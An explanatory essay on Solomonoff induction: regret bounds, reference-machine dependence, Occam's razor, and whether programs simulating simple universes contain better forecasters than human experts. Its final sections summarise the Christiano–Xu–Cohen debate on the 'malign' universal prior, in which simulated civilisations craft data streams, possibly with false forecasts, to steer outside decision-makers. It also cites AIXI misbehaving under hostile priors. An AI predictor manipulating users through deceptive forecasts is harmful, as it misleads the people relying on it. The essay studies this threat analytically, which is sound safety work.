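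One can supply the data set D by placing it at the start of the sequence, but Young argues that the order of the items can add information the items themselves do not contain, for example if someone has sorted them. His alternative, Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction, spreads weight over all universal machines and reweights them by how well each predicts the items, treating the items as independent draws. Its total excess loss relative to the true source of the items is at most minus the logarithm of that source's starting weight. For a starting weight of 2^(−1,000) and 10,000 items, the average excess is at most 0.1 bits per item. Young also shows that updating on a data set this way amounts to choosing a different reference machine.

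It is hard to say where D begins for a human expert. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that evolution, education and culture have all added to the information a person starts with. A meteorologist's textbooks and weather maps leave out whatever her genes contribute. If the instructions for an infant's brain take 600 million bits, K(E | D) could remain very large even after q had received everything she ever read or saw. Some of those inherited bits are probably facts about the world that q would have to learn from observation.

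### Experts that no program can beat

Suppose each day has a 30% chance of rain, independent of every other day, and the expert always says 30%. She loses about 0.88 bits per day on average. No other forecast has a lower expected loss, so a shorter program can at best match her. A program that always says 40%, for example, would lose about 0.03 bits more per day on average.

A program can beat the true probabilities by luck, but large leads are unlikely. If the program is fixed in advance, the chance that it is at least b bits ahead at any given time is at most 2^(−b), or 1 in 1,024 for a lead of 10 bits. Choosing the program after seeing the data makes a lucky winner much easier to find. But because the weights of all programs sum to at most one, the chance that any program leads by its own length plus 10 bits is still at most 1 in 1,024. If someone searches past weather records and finds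 a 2,000-bit program that beat the expert by 1,500 bits, that could be luck. A lead of 2,010 bits would be strong evidence that the expert's probabilities were not the true ones.

Short programs also cannot beat an expert whose advantage consists of incompressible facts if the data keep drawing on new ones. If she has memorised a 500,000-bit random key and the data reveal it one bit at a time, she loses nothing, while a short program loses about one bit at nearly every step until the key runs out. Other experts, such as Laplace's rule, already take so little code that hardly any program could be "much shorter". The computer scientist Shane Legg also proved that, for any given length, there are computable sequences that no predictor shorter than that can learn.

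### The choice of reference machine

These program lengths depend on the reference machine, but switching between suitable machines changes each one by at most a constant c, the length of a program that translates between the machines. This result is called the invariance theorem.

Not every universal machine is suitable. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a machine that accepts only a row of ones and identifies the program's input by how many there are. Such a machine can run any program, but an input of 20 bits may take a million ones. The difference in input length from an ordinary machine then grows without limit, and the theorem fails.

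Even among suitable machines, someone can rig the choice to make any expert short. An ordinary machine can be modified to run E if the first bit of input is 1, and to treat the rest of the input as usual if it is 0. E is now one bit long, and every other program is one bit longer than before. In the earlier example, q started 998,000 bits ahead of E. On the rigged machine, q starts 2,000 bits behind, and no program can be much shorter than E.

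Rigging the machine doesn't change the forecasts of q and E, so their log losses stay the same, and which one predicts better still depends only on the two predictors and the data. Only the "much shorter" part of the strong claim depends on the machine. If the translators between two machines are at most c bits long in each direction, the difference in length between q and E changes by at most 2c. With a difference of 998,000 bits, q therefore stays shorter than E as long as c is below 499,000. The rigged machine falls outside this limit because a translator from it to the ordinary machine has to contain E.

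The choice of machine can permanently affect the mixture's own forecasts. Sterkenburg's doctoral thesis, *Universal Prediction* (2018), considers two mixtures that each give a weight of 0.9 to a different infinite sequence. As more of one sequence appears, one mixture always assigns everything seen so far a probability of at least 0.9, while the other's probability for it eventually falls to 0.1 or less. Both mixtures' forecasts for the next bit still approach certainty in this example. But Sterkenburg also proves that for every universal machine there is another machine, and a sequence, for which the two mixtures' next-bit forecasts never converge. No program can generate such a sequence, since all universal mixtures converge on every computable one.

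### When a finite constant is too large

The constant in the invariance theorem is finite, but it can be larger than the number of observations a person makes in a lifetime. Someone who forecasts the chance of rain every day for 80 years makes about 29,000 forecasts, and would lose about 29,000 bits by always saying 50%. If the translator between two machines is a million bits long, the theorem allows their mixtures to differ by a million bits of log loss, which is over thirty times as much. The theorem doesn't limit the translator's length, so it could also be a quadrillion bits.

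The constant c from the invariance theorem can be more harmful when a predictor only approximates the mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on one machine's mixture and tested on tasks weighted by another's. The guarantee on its average performance keeps the same form, but the relative weight of a task can change by a factor of up to 4^c, which is more than 10^60 for c = 100 bits.

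One reply is that people receive far more data than 29,000 forecasts. A video feed of a million bits per second delivers about 2.5 quadrillion bits in 80 years, so a million-bit constant is negligible per bit. This answers the objection for the feed as a whole but helps the rain forecaster less, because the bound covers total loss and much of the excess could still fall on the days she cares about.

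Another reply is that sensible people would never choose a rigged machine. Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices to differ little from one another. But it is hard to say what makes a machine reasonable without relying on another machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that requiring a short translator to some standard machine only moves the choice to the standard. According to Sterkenburg's thesis, the physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing by letting universal machines emulate one another at random and asking how often each would turn up in the long run. The long-run distribution he needed does not exist, and he concluded that "there is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence". Solomonoff looked for an objective machine for years but eventually accepted the choice as a subjective way of putting in prior information.

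Ebtekar and colleagues accept that conclusion. They describe a computer with a command line and internet access, on which a short command can fetch a programming language, a data set or a trained model. If a better machine is known, its description is already in the background information, so programs can use it with little added length. This makes the constant small for any method that people could obtain. It also makes many experts short programs. If a forecaster's software can be downloaded, its length relative to that background is the length of the download command, and few programs could be much shorter.

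*Realism about the external world* (2026) applies a stricter standard, under which a theory built on universal machines predicts only what holds for every choice of machine. The weak claim meets this standard, since some constant bounds the regret on any machine. The claim that a particular q is much shorter than a particular E does not, because a rigged machine can reverse it. Defending the strong claim requires naming a class of acceptable machines, and a limit on the length of their translators would be enough.

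These replies all concern prediction, but AIXI, an idealised agent, uses a universal mixture to choose its actions. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) know of no invariance theorem for AIXI, and they describe unlucky or hostile choices of machine that make it misbehave drastically.

### Whether simplicity does any work

Sterkenburg doubts that the theorems about Solomonoff induction justify Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, although many introductions present Solomonoff induction as a justification of it. The proof of the regret bound uses dominance, which requires only that every program have positive weight. Swapping the weights of a 2,000-bit program and a million-bit program would exchange the mixture's regret bounds against them, but both bounds would still be constant.

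Some preference for programs early in a list is unavoidable. At most 1,000 programs can have a weight of 0.001 or more, so the weights must eventually shrink along any infinite list. But they don't have to halve with each extra bit, or favour a 2,000-bit program over a particular million-bit one. Sterkenburg points to a theorem that feeding the machine flips of a biased coin instead of a fair one gives the same class of universal mixtures. If the coin lands on 0 nine times out of ten, a ten-bit program of all zeros has a weight of about 0.35, while a ten-bit program of all ones has a weight of one in ten billion.

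He also argues in his thesis that the usual argument for Occam's razor is circular. It shows that the mixture, which appears to prefer simplicity, will converge on the truth if the data come from a source in the mixture's class. If a source counts as simple because it belongs to that class, the argument assumes a simple world in order to show that a preference for simplicity works.

An example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows how much a prediction can depend on a preference among rules. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and we know that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. The natural guess is that it leaves every number unchanged, so 0 gives 0. A cubic formula fits the three known cases equally well, but it turns 0 into 9. There are 19^16 rules that fit, and each possible answer for 0 comes from the same number of them. Past success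 with simple rules cannot break the tie without a further assumption, because inferring from past problems to the next one raises the same difficulty.

One defence of short programs is that they are within reach, meaning that someone typing at random would have a fair chance of producing them. A predictor with low regret against all such programs does nearly as well as any method its user could have adopted, which is a good reason to use the Solomonoff mixture as a standard. But it is no reason to expect a 2,000-bit program to forecast better than a million-bit expert, because a program within reach can still be inaccurate. That stronger claim needs other support, such as evidence that the world follows simple laws and that such laws can give rise to excellent predictors.

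## Simple physical laws as programs that contain predictors

The known laws of physics take up little space on paper, yet a world that follows them has produced people who forecast well. If a short program can simulate a world like that, it contains forecasters, and some of them may be much better than any human expert. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A short program can encode simple laws and a simple starting state for a world.
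2. If the program runs long enough, the world produces life.
3. Life evolves into beings that reason.
4. With vast time and resources, these reasoners can predict the expert's subject better than she does.
5. Therefore, a short program contains better predictors than the expert.

The conclusion stops short of the strong claim, because a program can have a brilliant forecaster somewhere inside it and still output nothing useful.

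### Yudkowsky's 400-bit civilisation

Most of these premises appear in Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence*. He first imagines a computer with unlimited memory that simulates our universe, including every region of space and every branch of quantum history. He puts the Kolmogorov complexity of the result at "500 bits, or whatever the size of the true laws of physics". The number is a placeholder, and he gives no calculation for it.

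A planet can take more bits to describe than the universe around it, because a program that prints only Earth must also specify where Earth is. Similarly, the physicist Max Tegmark points out in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* that a trivial program can list all the whole numbers, but singling out a typical number n takes about log₂ n bits. For a number with a billion digits, that is about 3.3 billion bits.

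The essay's 400-bit program creates a different universe. Life evolves on one of its planets, develops science, builds computers and spreads through space. Over trillions of years or far longer, it grows into a network of superintelligent minds that share what they learn. The program then flashes a message across the sky with a problem, instructions for replying, and a threat to destroy the universe if the answer is wrong. The 400-bit figure is also a guess, which Yudkowsky qualifies with "or however long the original program was".

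Yudkowsky suspects that 400 bits is too many, and bets that a Turing machine with about 15 states could produce such a civilisation. The rules of a 15-state machine take 180 bits, by the same method that gave 46 bits for the five-state Busy Beaver machine. He supports the bet by pointing to the Busy Beaver problem, in which tiny machines run for an enormous number of steps before halting. But a machine could spend all those steps counting, so a long run is weak evidence of life.

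### The length of physical law

An equation on paper is shorter than a program that simulates it, because the reader already knows what the symbols mean. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimates the length of a full description of gravity plus the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and the forces other than gravity. The equations fit on one line, and the 20 or so measured constants fill the rest of the page. Defining the symbols takes a second page, and defining numbers and sets takes a third. Hutter guesses that a working simulation would need about ten pages, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest program might be a tenth of that. He calls these rule-of-thumb numbers and warns that the axioms of the combined theory are probably inconsistent.

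The constants alone could exceed Yudkowsky's figure, since 20 constants at nine decimal digits each (about 30 bits) take 600 bits. A deeper theory might derive them from something shorter.

Invented worlds can be much simpler. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay on LessWrong, lists programs for the game that take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. It allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 for a rule that reads the output, and suggests 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe that gives rise to reasoners. The starting pattern is the most speculative part, because the author is only guessing that one of that size leads to intelligent life. The essay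 does mention a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and, in a variant of the game, a 12-cell pattern that copies itself.

| World | Length in bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Game of Life, rules only | 48 to 768 | Working programs in different languages |
| Yudkowsky's 15-state machine | 180 | A bet |
| Yudkowsky's simulated civilisation | 400 | A guess |
| A simple universe with reasoners, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* | 80 to 8,000 | A guess based on the Game of Life |
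| Our physics, according to Yudkowsky | 500 | A placeholder |
| Our physics, according to Hutter | 16,000 to 160,000 | A rule-of-thumb count of pages |

Even the longest estimate is well below the expert's million bits in the earlier examples. The estimate matters more when the program and the expert share training data. In the example where sharing data cut the expert's length to 50,000 bits, a 160,000-bit simulation of our physics would be longer than the expert.

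The program must also specify the starting state, but Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, argues that this could take few bits. He assumes that the early universe was so symmetrical that a short description covered it. Quantum uncertainty then put matter into a mixture of slightly different arrangements, and gravity amplified the differences until Earth formed in many different places at once. Describing the one outcome an observer sees takes a huge amount of information, but the wave function, which covers all the outcomes, still follows from the simple starting state and the laws.

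*Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, a reply to Tegmark, asks whether physics deals with the complexity of the whole or with the information that observers see in their own branch. The observed branch matters for forecasting, because the meteorologist's log loss depends on whether it rains where she is. A program that generates both a wet and a dry branch hasn't yet predicted which one she will see.

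### What randomness would cost

Tegmark's argument requires that the wave function never collapses, meaning that no random process selects one outcome and discards the rest. If it does collapse, each measurement of a particle's spin adds one bit to the description of the universe when the two results are equally likely. A program that reproduced a million such results would be about as long as the million-bit expert, even if the physical laws in it were short.

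The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed two ways a program for the universe could avoid storing the results of random events. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), he suggests computing every possible history, since a program that runs them all does not need to store the random results of any particular one. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, he suggests that the apparently random results are pseudo-random, generated by a short program. He predicts that even radioactive beta decay follows such a hidden pattern, although physicists generally regard such events as truly random.

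The argument from simple laws does not need either proposal about our own universe. The program can generate any history that produces good reasoners, not just ours, so its designer can use pseudo-random noise even if nature contains none.

There is some reason to think that life would arise just as well with pseudo-random noise as with true noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the pseudo-random generators used in cryptography. Cryptographers conjecture that such a generator can stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. If life usually arose with true noise but rarely with the generator's output, simulating the world and checking for life would distinguish the two. The conjecture covers only tests that are efficient relative to the seed's length, so a world with a very long history might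 need a longer seed, which would make the program longer.

### From universal rules to life

Very simple rules can support any computation. Rule 110 works on a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and sets each cell's next value from its own current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the rule. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, and *Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023) dates his proof to 2004.

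Cook's proof uses a cyclic tag system, which has a string of data and a fixed list of strings to append. At each step, the system deletes the first symbol of the data. If that symbol was a 1, the system appends the current string from the list to the data. It then moves to the next string on the list, returning to the start after the last one. With the list 101, 110, 10 and the data 11, the data become 1101, then 101110, then 0111010. A cyclic tag system can imitate any Turing machine, and Rule 110 can imitate a universal cyclic tag system.

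In this construction, the starting row contains the program that Rule 110 runs. Someone has to encode the computation in that row and decode the answer from later rows. Cook specified the encoding, and *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) fills in the details of the decoding. Universality shows that for any given computation, some starting row makes Rule 110 carry it out. This includes a simulation of life, if a program can simulate life. Universality does not show that the row is short, or that a typical row would do the same.

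Schmidhuber's program for computing all universes removes most of the doubt about program length. It runs the first program on every second step, the second program on every second remaining step, and so on. The tenth program gets only one step in 1,024, but no program has to wait for another to finish. Schmidhuber notes that this very short procedure eventually computes every time step of every computable universe. If our universe is computable, the procedure will eventually produce life on Earth. A universal rule such as Rule 110 can run the procedure from one fixed starting row.

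That establishes the second and third premises for at least one short program, provided that our universe is computable. However, the program also generates every lifeless universe, of which there are many. Schmidhuber shows by counting that most possible histories are nearly incompressible. With his three-symbol alphabet, fewer than one in 59,000 histories of a given length have a description more than ten symbols shorter than the history itself. In the rest, past experience is almost no help in predicting the future, so nothing could learn. Regularity isn't enough either, since a universe of endless commas is perfectly regular but contains nothing that could learn.

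Rules of the same length can also produce very different worlds. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a given eight-bit rule. The models quickly mastered Rule 15, which gives a repeating pattern, but made no progress on Rule 30, which gives what looks like noise. They kept improving with more training on Rule 54, which produces moving structures that a model can gradually learn to recognise.

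Experiments on artificial life test whether self-copying, one of the first requirements for evolution, needs a carefully chosen start. *Computational Life* (2024), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, reports that self-replicating programs tend to arise from random ones without any goal or score. In one system, BFF, the computer repeatedly picks two 64-byte strings at random from a population, joins them, and runs the combined string as a program that can overwrite itself. It then splits the string and returns both halves to the population. Eventually, a string that copies itself over its partners takes over the population.

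The 2024 work attributed the appearance of replicators to interactions between programs. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same group at Google, found in *BFF* that chance alone produces them about as well. The interacting system produced its first replicator after an average of 5 million programs. Sampling completely random strings took 29 million, but sampling with better-chosen byte frequencies took only 94,000. A replicator still needs interaction to spread.

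Judging by these numbers, replication seems to require few bits once a suitable language exists. A chance of one in 29 million corresponds to about 25 bits, and one in 94,000 to about 17 bits. But BFF includes an instruction for copying a byte, and the laws of a simple universe might not include anything as convenient.

### From replicators to reasoners

A replicator that only copies itself is far from a forecaster. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) tested whether replicators could also learn to solve problems. They started with about 524,000 random programs of 32 bytes each, written in the machine code of a real microprocessor, and divided them among 32 separate grids. Each grid had its own polynomial, such as a quadratic or a cubic. A program that computed its grid's polynomial correctly had more chances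 to interact with others, but it still had to copy itself.

Both abilities evolved from random bytes within a million rounds. The first successful replicators reduced the number of problems solved because they used all 32 bytes for copying. More compact replicators later took over and left room for other code.

Success on the harder polynomials depended on how Cicala and colleagues arranged the population. Populations that evolved in isolation on one complex polynomial consistently failed, even when the researchers rewarded partial progress. Populations succeeded when the grids covered a range of problems and 5% of interactions drew a partner from the whole population. Solutions to easy problems could then spread and become starting points for harder ones.

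This gives the third premise only modest support. The designers supplied the polynomials and checked the answers, whereas in a simulated universe, physics alone would have to produce problems of graded difficulty for the inhabitants. Evaluating a polynomial on whole numbers from 0 to 15 is also much easier than forecasting the weather.

Earth is the only planet where evolution is known to have produced reasoners that do science. We could not have found ourselves on a planet where it failed, so our existence is weak evidence of how often it succeeds. The argument works even if the odds are very low, because a program without limits on time or memory can simulate as many planets as necessary. But the argument requires a world that keeps producing new conditions instead of dying out or repeating itself.

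### What a closed world can learn

A closed program has no source of information except its own code, which may seem to limit what its inhabitants can know. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant. Running the program can't raise the Kolmogorov complexity of the result above the complexity of what went in, apart from this constant. A 400-bit universe therefore still has a complexity of about 400 bits after a trillion years.

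Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity and Intelligence* that this limit does not restrict mathematical ability. Adding random bits to a mind would raise its complexity without helping it prove anything. He traces the civilisation's knowledge back through its earlier discoveries to its first intelligent beings, and from them to natural selection, which keeps whatever works. Natural selection follows from the laws of that universe. At each stage, something generalises from experience, and the whole sequence can take place inside a sealed box.

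AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess only by playing against itself, is a real example on a small scale. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of chess and the learning method have short descriptions, but the trained network plays at a superhuman level and stores megabytes of information. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is still low because a short program can repeat the training. But for anyone with limited computing power, knowing the training method is very different from having the trained network. AlphaZero supports the idea that a short program can produce a large and skilful predictor, but it does not show that evolution would find one, since people designed the learning method and chose the game.

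Some of an expert's million bits may be shortcuts that save computation. In the Game of Life, someone who cannot compute every step can still predict roughly what will happen by learning which patterns stay still, which move, and what happens when they collide. That knowledge takes more bits to describe than the rules do. Finzi and colleagues observed the same trade-off in a related experiment, in which they trained models on Rule 54. With little computing power, the best model predicted the final row directly and learned more and more patterns. Above a certain level of computing power, a model that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better with a much shorter description. A program with no time limit might replace many of an expert's rules of thumb with direct calculation.

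Computation alone cannot supply facts about the expert's own world. Good chess strategy follows from the rules of chess, but the height of a hill near the meteorologist's town does not follow from the laws of a different universe. Yudkowsky similarly says that looking at the stars helps people work out where in the universe they are but teaches them little mathematics they could not have learned from a simulation. Like any short program, the simulated reasoners would lose bits on such facts until the meteorologist's data revealed them.

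The reasoners may also need to learn our physics. If the program simulates a universe with our laws, they can study how air and water behave before seeing any of our weather, but the program may need 16,000 bits or more. A 400-bit program that simulates a universe with different laws is much shorter, but the inhabitants would have to infer our laws from the data, and their early forecasts would be worse. If they reasoned as well as the universal mixture, learning our laws would add at most about as many bits to their log loss as it takes to state those laws. Simulating a simpler universe may therefore reduce the total of program length and log loss only slightly or not at all.

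### Containing a predictor and being one

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a program can contain a good predictor without helping anyone predict. In an extreme example from Hutter, a very short program prints the whole numbers in binary as one endless string, 1 10 11 100 101 and so on. The string contains a perfect rain forecast for the next century, but specifying its location takes about as many bits as writing out the forecast.

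The program that runs all universes has a milder version of the same problem. It contains our universe if ours is computable, but selecting ours from the rest requires the equivalent of our universe's own program. Hutter therefore judges a theory by its length plus the length of the instructions for locating the observer. By this measure, the program for all universes is slightly worse than an ordinary theory of our universe, because it adds some code without shortening the rest of the description.

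This program contains every computable predictor, including the expert and any that beats her, so the fifth line of the argument is easy to satisfy. The premises about life and evolution are useful only if they make the good predictors easier to pick out.

Natural selection might provide a short way to pick out a good predictor. Yudkowsky imagines a program that runs an evolutionary tournament among 10^44 organisms, an estimate of how many creatures have lived on Earth, and prints the one with the highest score. The winner's Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the length of the code for the tournament and its scoring rule, however intricate the winner is. An arbitrary member of the population could take far more bits to single out. If a short scoring rule reliably selects an excellent forecaster, the forecaster has a short description.

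For the tournament program to count as a predictor in the strong claim, it must also give the winner the meteorologist's observations and turn the winner's answers into probabilities, and the winner has to cooperate. The code for selecting the winner, informing it and reading its answers counts towards the program's length. If this extra code took 5,000 bits, a program with a 400-bit universe would be about 185 times shorter than the million-bit expert. If it took two million bits, the program would be about twice as long as the expert, and the simplicity of its laws would make almost no difference to the comparison.

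## The bits needed to read a prediction out of a simulated world

To work as a predictor, a program that simulates a world needs instructions for where and when to look in that world and how to turn what it finds into probabilities. Specifying the place and time adds bits to the program's length.

### Locating the observer

Even a program that simulates our own universe needs instructions for locating the observer's data, because it computes everything that ever happens, while the meteorologist's data come from one rain gauge. Hutter counts these instructions as part of a theory's length. He therefore splits a theory of everything into two programs, one that generates the universe and one that extracts what a single observer records. He uses a video camera as the observer to avoid disputes about human perception.

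His example of the trade-off between the two lengths comes from astronomy. A model with the Earth at the centre gives the planets' positions in our sky almost directly. A model with the Sun at the centre needs extra code to convert its positions into the ones we see. If both models fitted the astronomical tables of 1600 perfectly, the Sun-centred one would be better only if its simpler orbits saved more bits than the conversion added.

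Hutter estimates that locating an observer takes only about 111 bits. About 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so the Sun's position in a list ordered by date of formation takes about 75 bits. Picking Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person from seven billion takes 33. These bits cover only the index numbers, and the program also needs code that can recognise a star, a planet and a person in a simulation of elementary particles.

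Coordinates would make that code unnecessary. A position in the observable universe takes about 290 bits to the nearest centimetre, and a time since the Big Bang takes about 70 bits to the nearest millisecond. But the rain gauge moves with the Earth, so the program has to track it. The program must also convert the gauge's physical state into the numbers the meteorologist sees, which could easily take more bits than the location.

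### Asking the inhabitants

A program that simulates a civilisation can ask it for forecasts. The program copies the past data into the simulated world, waits for a reply and outputs it. When the next observation arrives, the program copies that in too. The theory sets no limit on running time, so a trillion simulated years can pass between one daily rainfall observation and the next.

To copy the data into the simulated world, the program must specify a place, a time and a code, such as switching a cell on for a wet day and off for a dry one. The inhabitants then have to notice the signal and realise that they should continue it. The program could include instructions in their language, but it would then have to contain a description of that language. Alternatively, it can present a long series of questions, each followed by the right answer, from which the inhabitants must work out the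 pattern.

The program must also find someone able to answer. Code that recognises a mind in raw physics would probably be long. A shorter rule is to read a single reply cell, on the assumption that whoever controls it late in the world's history is capable. The program could instead read many cells and give more weight to those whose past replies forecast well. This shortens the program but can add as much to its prediction loss, because an average over a million cells can lose up to 20 bits more than the best cell, and specifying one cell in a million also takes 20 bits.

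The program needs a rule that turns the inhabitants' reply into a probability, for instance by treating eight cells as a number and rescaling it. The inhabitants will learn to use this rule only if something in their world depends on how well they forecast. In Yudkowsky's story of the 400-bit universe, the incentive was a threat to destroy everything, and that threat would also take some code.

### Letting the inhabitants guess

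In the other design, the program runs the simulated world without feeding it any data and outputs whatever appears at one simple place in it, such as the state of a particular cell at regular intervals. Such a program is a generator, so it keeps its weight in the universal mixture only while its output matches the data. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2016 essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?* that some simulated civilisations would deliberately produce matching output.

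His argument starts with inhabitants who discover that their laws of physics are simple. They conclude that a short program could generate their world, and that the program therefore has noticeable weight in the universal mixture. If someone in another world uses the mixture to make decisions, the inhabitants can influence those decisions through what they write. They work out the simplest ways a program could read bits out of their world. They also simulate other worlds, looking for people who use the mixture and the data those people feed into it. Then they write out one of these data streams from its beginning, followed by a continuation of their choice, which may or may not be honest.

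This design can be very short because the inhabitants do work that would otherwise need code. Christiano illustrates this with the Game of Life. If our world ran on its rules, a file on a hard drive would be a huge moving pattern of cells, and a program would need a lot of code to find and decode it. A civilisation in that world could instead build machinery that makes one chosen cell take the right values in turn. This might take a billion years, but it would not make the program longer.

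The reading has to start after the inhabitants have gained control of the chosen place, an objection Mark Xu discusses in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A rule that reads a cell from the first moment of a Game of Life world would output a long stretch of meaningless bits before anyone evolved. Christiano answers that a program reading a camera on Earth also has to specify a starting time. Some very large numbers, such as 10^100, have short descriptions, so the inhabitants can plan to be ready at a time that is easy to describe.

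Some places change too fast for anyone to control. It may be physically impossible to build a machine that sets a cell to an arbitrary value at every step. Xu expects the inhabitants to use the simplest place they can control.

The inhabitants must also choose which stream to write. Different programs of this kind produce different streams, and only those that produce the meteorologist's data keep their weight. If one in a million does, the choice of stream takes about 20 bits. Chance events in our world don't affect the comparison, because the inhabitants cannot foresee them, and these programs therefore lose weight on them as fast as a program that simulates our world and spreads its probability over the possible outcomes.

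### A ledger of the costs

The table compares the two designs with the expert's own program and with a direct program, which simulates our own laws and reads the meteorologist's sensor. All the numbers are invented. The 400 bits and the million bits match earlier examples, and the 20,000 bits for our laws are near the lower end of Hutter's range.

| Bits for | Asking the inhabitants | Letting them guess | Direct program | Expert |
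|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 400 | 400 | 20,000 | – |
| Starting state | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | – |
| Passing in the data and the question | 1,500 | – | – | – |
| Location cost | 500 | 60 | 400 | – |
| Reading rule | 1,500 | 30 | 3,600 | – |
| Inhabitants guess the right place and decide to use it | – | 50 | – | – |
| Choice of target stream | – | 60 | – | – |
| Total | 4,000 | 700 | 25,000 | 1,000,000 |

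The shortest program of each kind may be shorter than its column suggests, because its parts could share code. A program doesn't have to keep its laws and its reading rule separate.

With these numbers, all three alternatives are far shorter than the expert. But in the earlier example where both sides received the same training data, the expert's length fell to 50,000 bits. The direct program would then be half as long as the expert, which hardly counts as "much shorter", while the program that asks the inhabitants would still be more than twelve times shorter.

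That program could lose its advantage over the direct program once log loss is counted too, because the inhabitants of its simulated world have to learn our laws from the data. Even if they reason as well as the universal mixture, learning the laws could add as much as about 25,000 bits of log loss, which is the direct program's length. The simulating program's length plus this extra loss could reach 29,000 bits, against 25,000 for the direct program.

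The guessing design seems to avoid this penalty, because its inhabitants find our world by simulating it and do not have to learn about it from our data. Specifying the target stream takes 60 bits if they choose among about 10^18 streams with equal probability. If they instead chose among all streams with the weights that the universal mixture gives them, specifying ours would take about 25,000 bits, which is already the length of the direct program, and the total would be about 25,640 bits. Whether the guessing design is shorter than the direct program therefore depends almost entirely on how far the inhabitants can narrow their choice.

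### Christiano's saving and Cohen's reply

Christiano expects a narrow choice because the inhabitants care only about streams that matter to decision-makers, not about temperature readings from inside a distant star. If streams that matter have one quadrillionth of the total weight, ignoring the rest raises the weight of each remaining stream by a factor of a quadrillion, which saves about 50 bits. Christiano calls this the anthropic update. He also argues that, averaged over all the places where people use the mixture for important decisions, the best log score comes from giving each stream a probability that matches how often it occurs there.

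The inhabitants can narrow the choice further by considering the reference machine. A civilisation can influence only people whose machine gives that civilisation's world a short program. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a suitable machine, which would save 20 to 30 bits. He also guesses that one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, which would save another 10 bits.

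Michael Cohen, who also works on AI safety, first objected in a 2021 reply that the inhabitants could not know where their world's output is read. On the machines he considers, the program writes its output to a separate tape that has no effect on the simulated world, so no experiment inside that world can reveal anything about the tape. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally simple one that writes a 0. In one of his examples, the inhabitants know everything about how their world runs except 80 output instructions, each of which could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". That leaves 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty.

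Christiano replied that the inhabitants do not need to know the output rule. Their guess will be right in some of the programs that contain them, and only those programs matter. If they confuse 0 with 1, the program outputs inverted bits, fails to match the data and loses its weight. They can also write to many places at once. Using made-up numbers as an illustration, he supposed that a fraction 2^−1000 of output rules would read a given camera on Earth and a fraction 2^−600 would read the highest-energy events in the universe, which a civilisation could control. The inhabitants would then have a 400-bit advantage.

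Cohen granted that the inhabitants know a little about the output, because it is probably simple relative to their world. Writing a string somewhere in the world therefore makes it somewhat more likely to appear in the output. He still thought they had extremely imprecise control over the output.

His second objection was that if restricting attention to important streams saves bits, a program can apply the restriction directly, without simulating any civilisation. Such a program would sample from the universal mixture but keep only the streams that matter to decision-makers. It would save as many bits as the inhabitants do, and both would then need the same number of additional bits to pick out our particular stream. The comparison therefore depends on whether it takes fewer bits to write the restriction into a program or to simulate a world whose inhabitants adopt it.

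Christiano anticipated a program of this kind in 2016. He expected it to be long because it has to contain a description of the universal mixture, and even simple interpreters are much longer than the simplest universes. Cohen answered that the inhabitants face the same overhead. He argued that a world that supports advanced life must also support general computation, so he saw no reason for the required calculation to arise less easily than life.

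Cohen then gave rough estimates for each step. He thought each range in the table had a 50% chance of containing the estimate he would reach after another hour's thought.

| Step | Cohen's estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoners with goals emerge | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet produced any output | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly which output they can control | 40 bits | 18–150 |
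| They decide to write streams that matter to decision-makers | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They later decide to give a false forecast | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| Total for the simulated reasoners | 96 bits | |
| The same restriction written directly into a program | 30 bits | 18–100 |

On these estimates, the direct restriction is 66 bits shorter and has about 7 × 10^19 times the weight. Cohen later lowered the third estimate to 25 bits, which reduces the difference to 51 bits.

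Christiano objected that the fourth and fifth estimates together imply that only about one civilisation in a million would attempt this, which he found surprisingly low. He also proposed replacing the first three steps with a shorter program that scans many possible worlds for signals that civilisations build to be found. He thought it very likely that some such signal would be easier to specify than "data that someone is using to make an important prediction". A signal can be extreme in some simple way, such as having the highest energy, whereas code that recognises importance has to recognise people, decisions and consequences.

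Cohen agreed that the scan would save a lot, but expected the two searches to differ by only 8 to 15 bits. A program that looks for signals also needs a rule for choosing between conflicting signals and for turning a physical object into bits. The exchange ended without agreement on which search is shorter.

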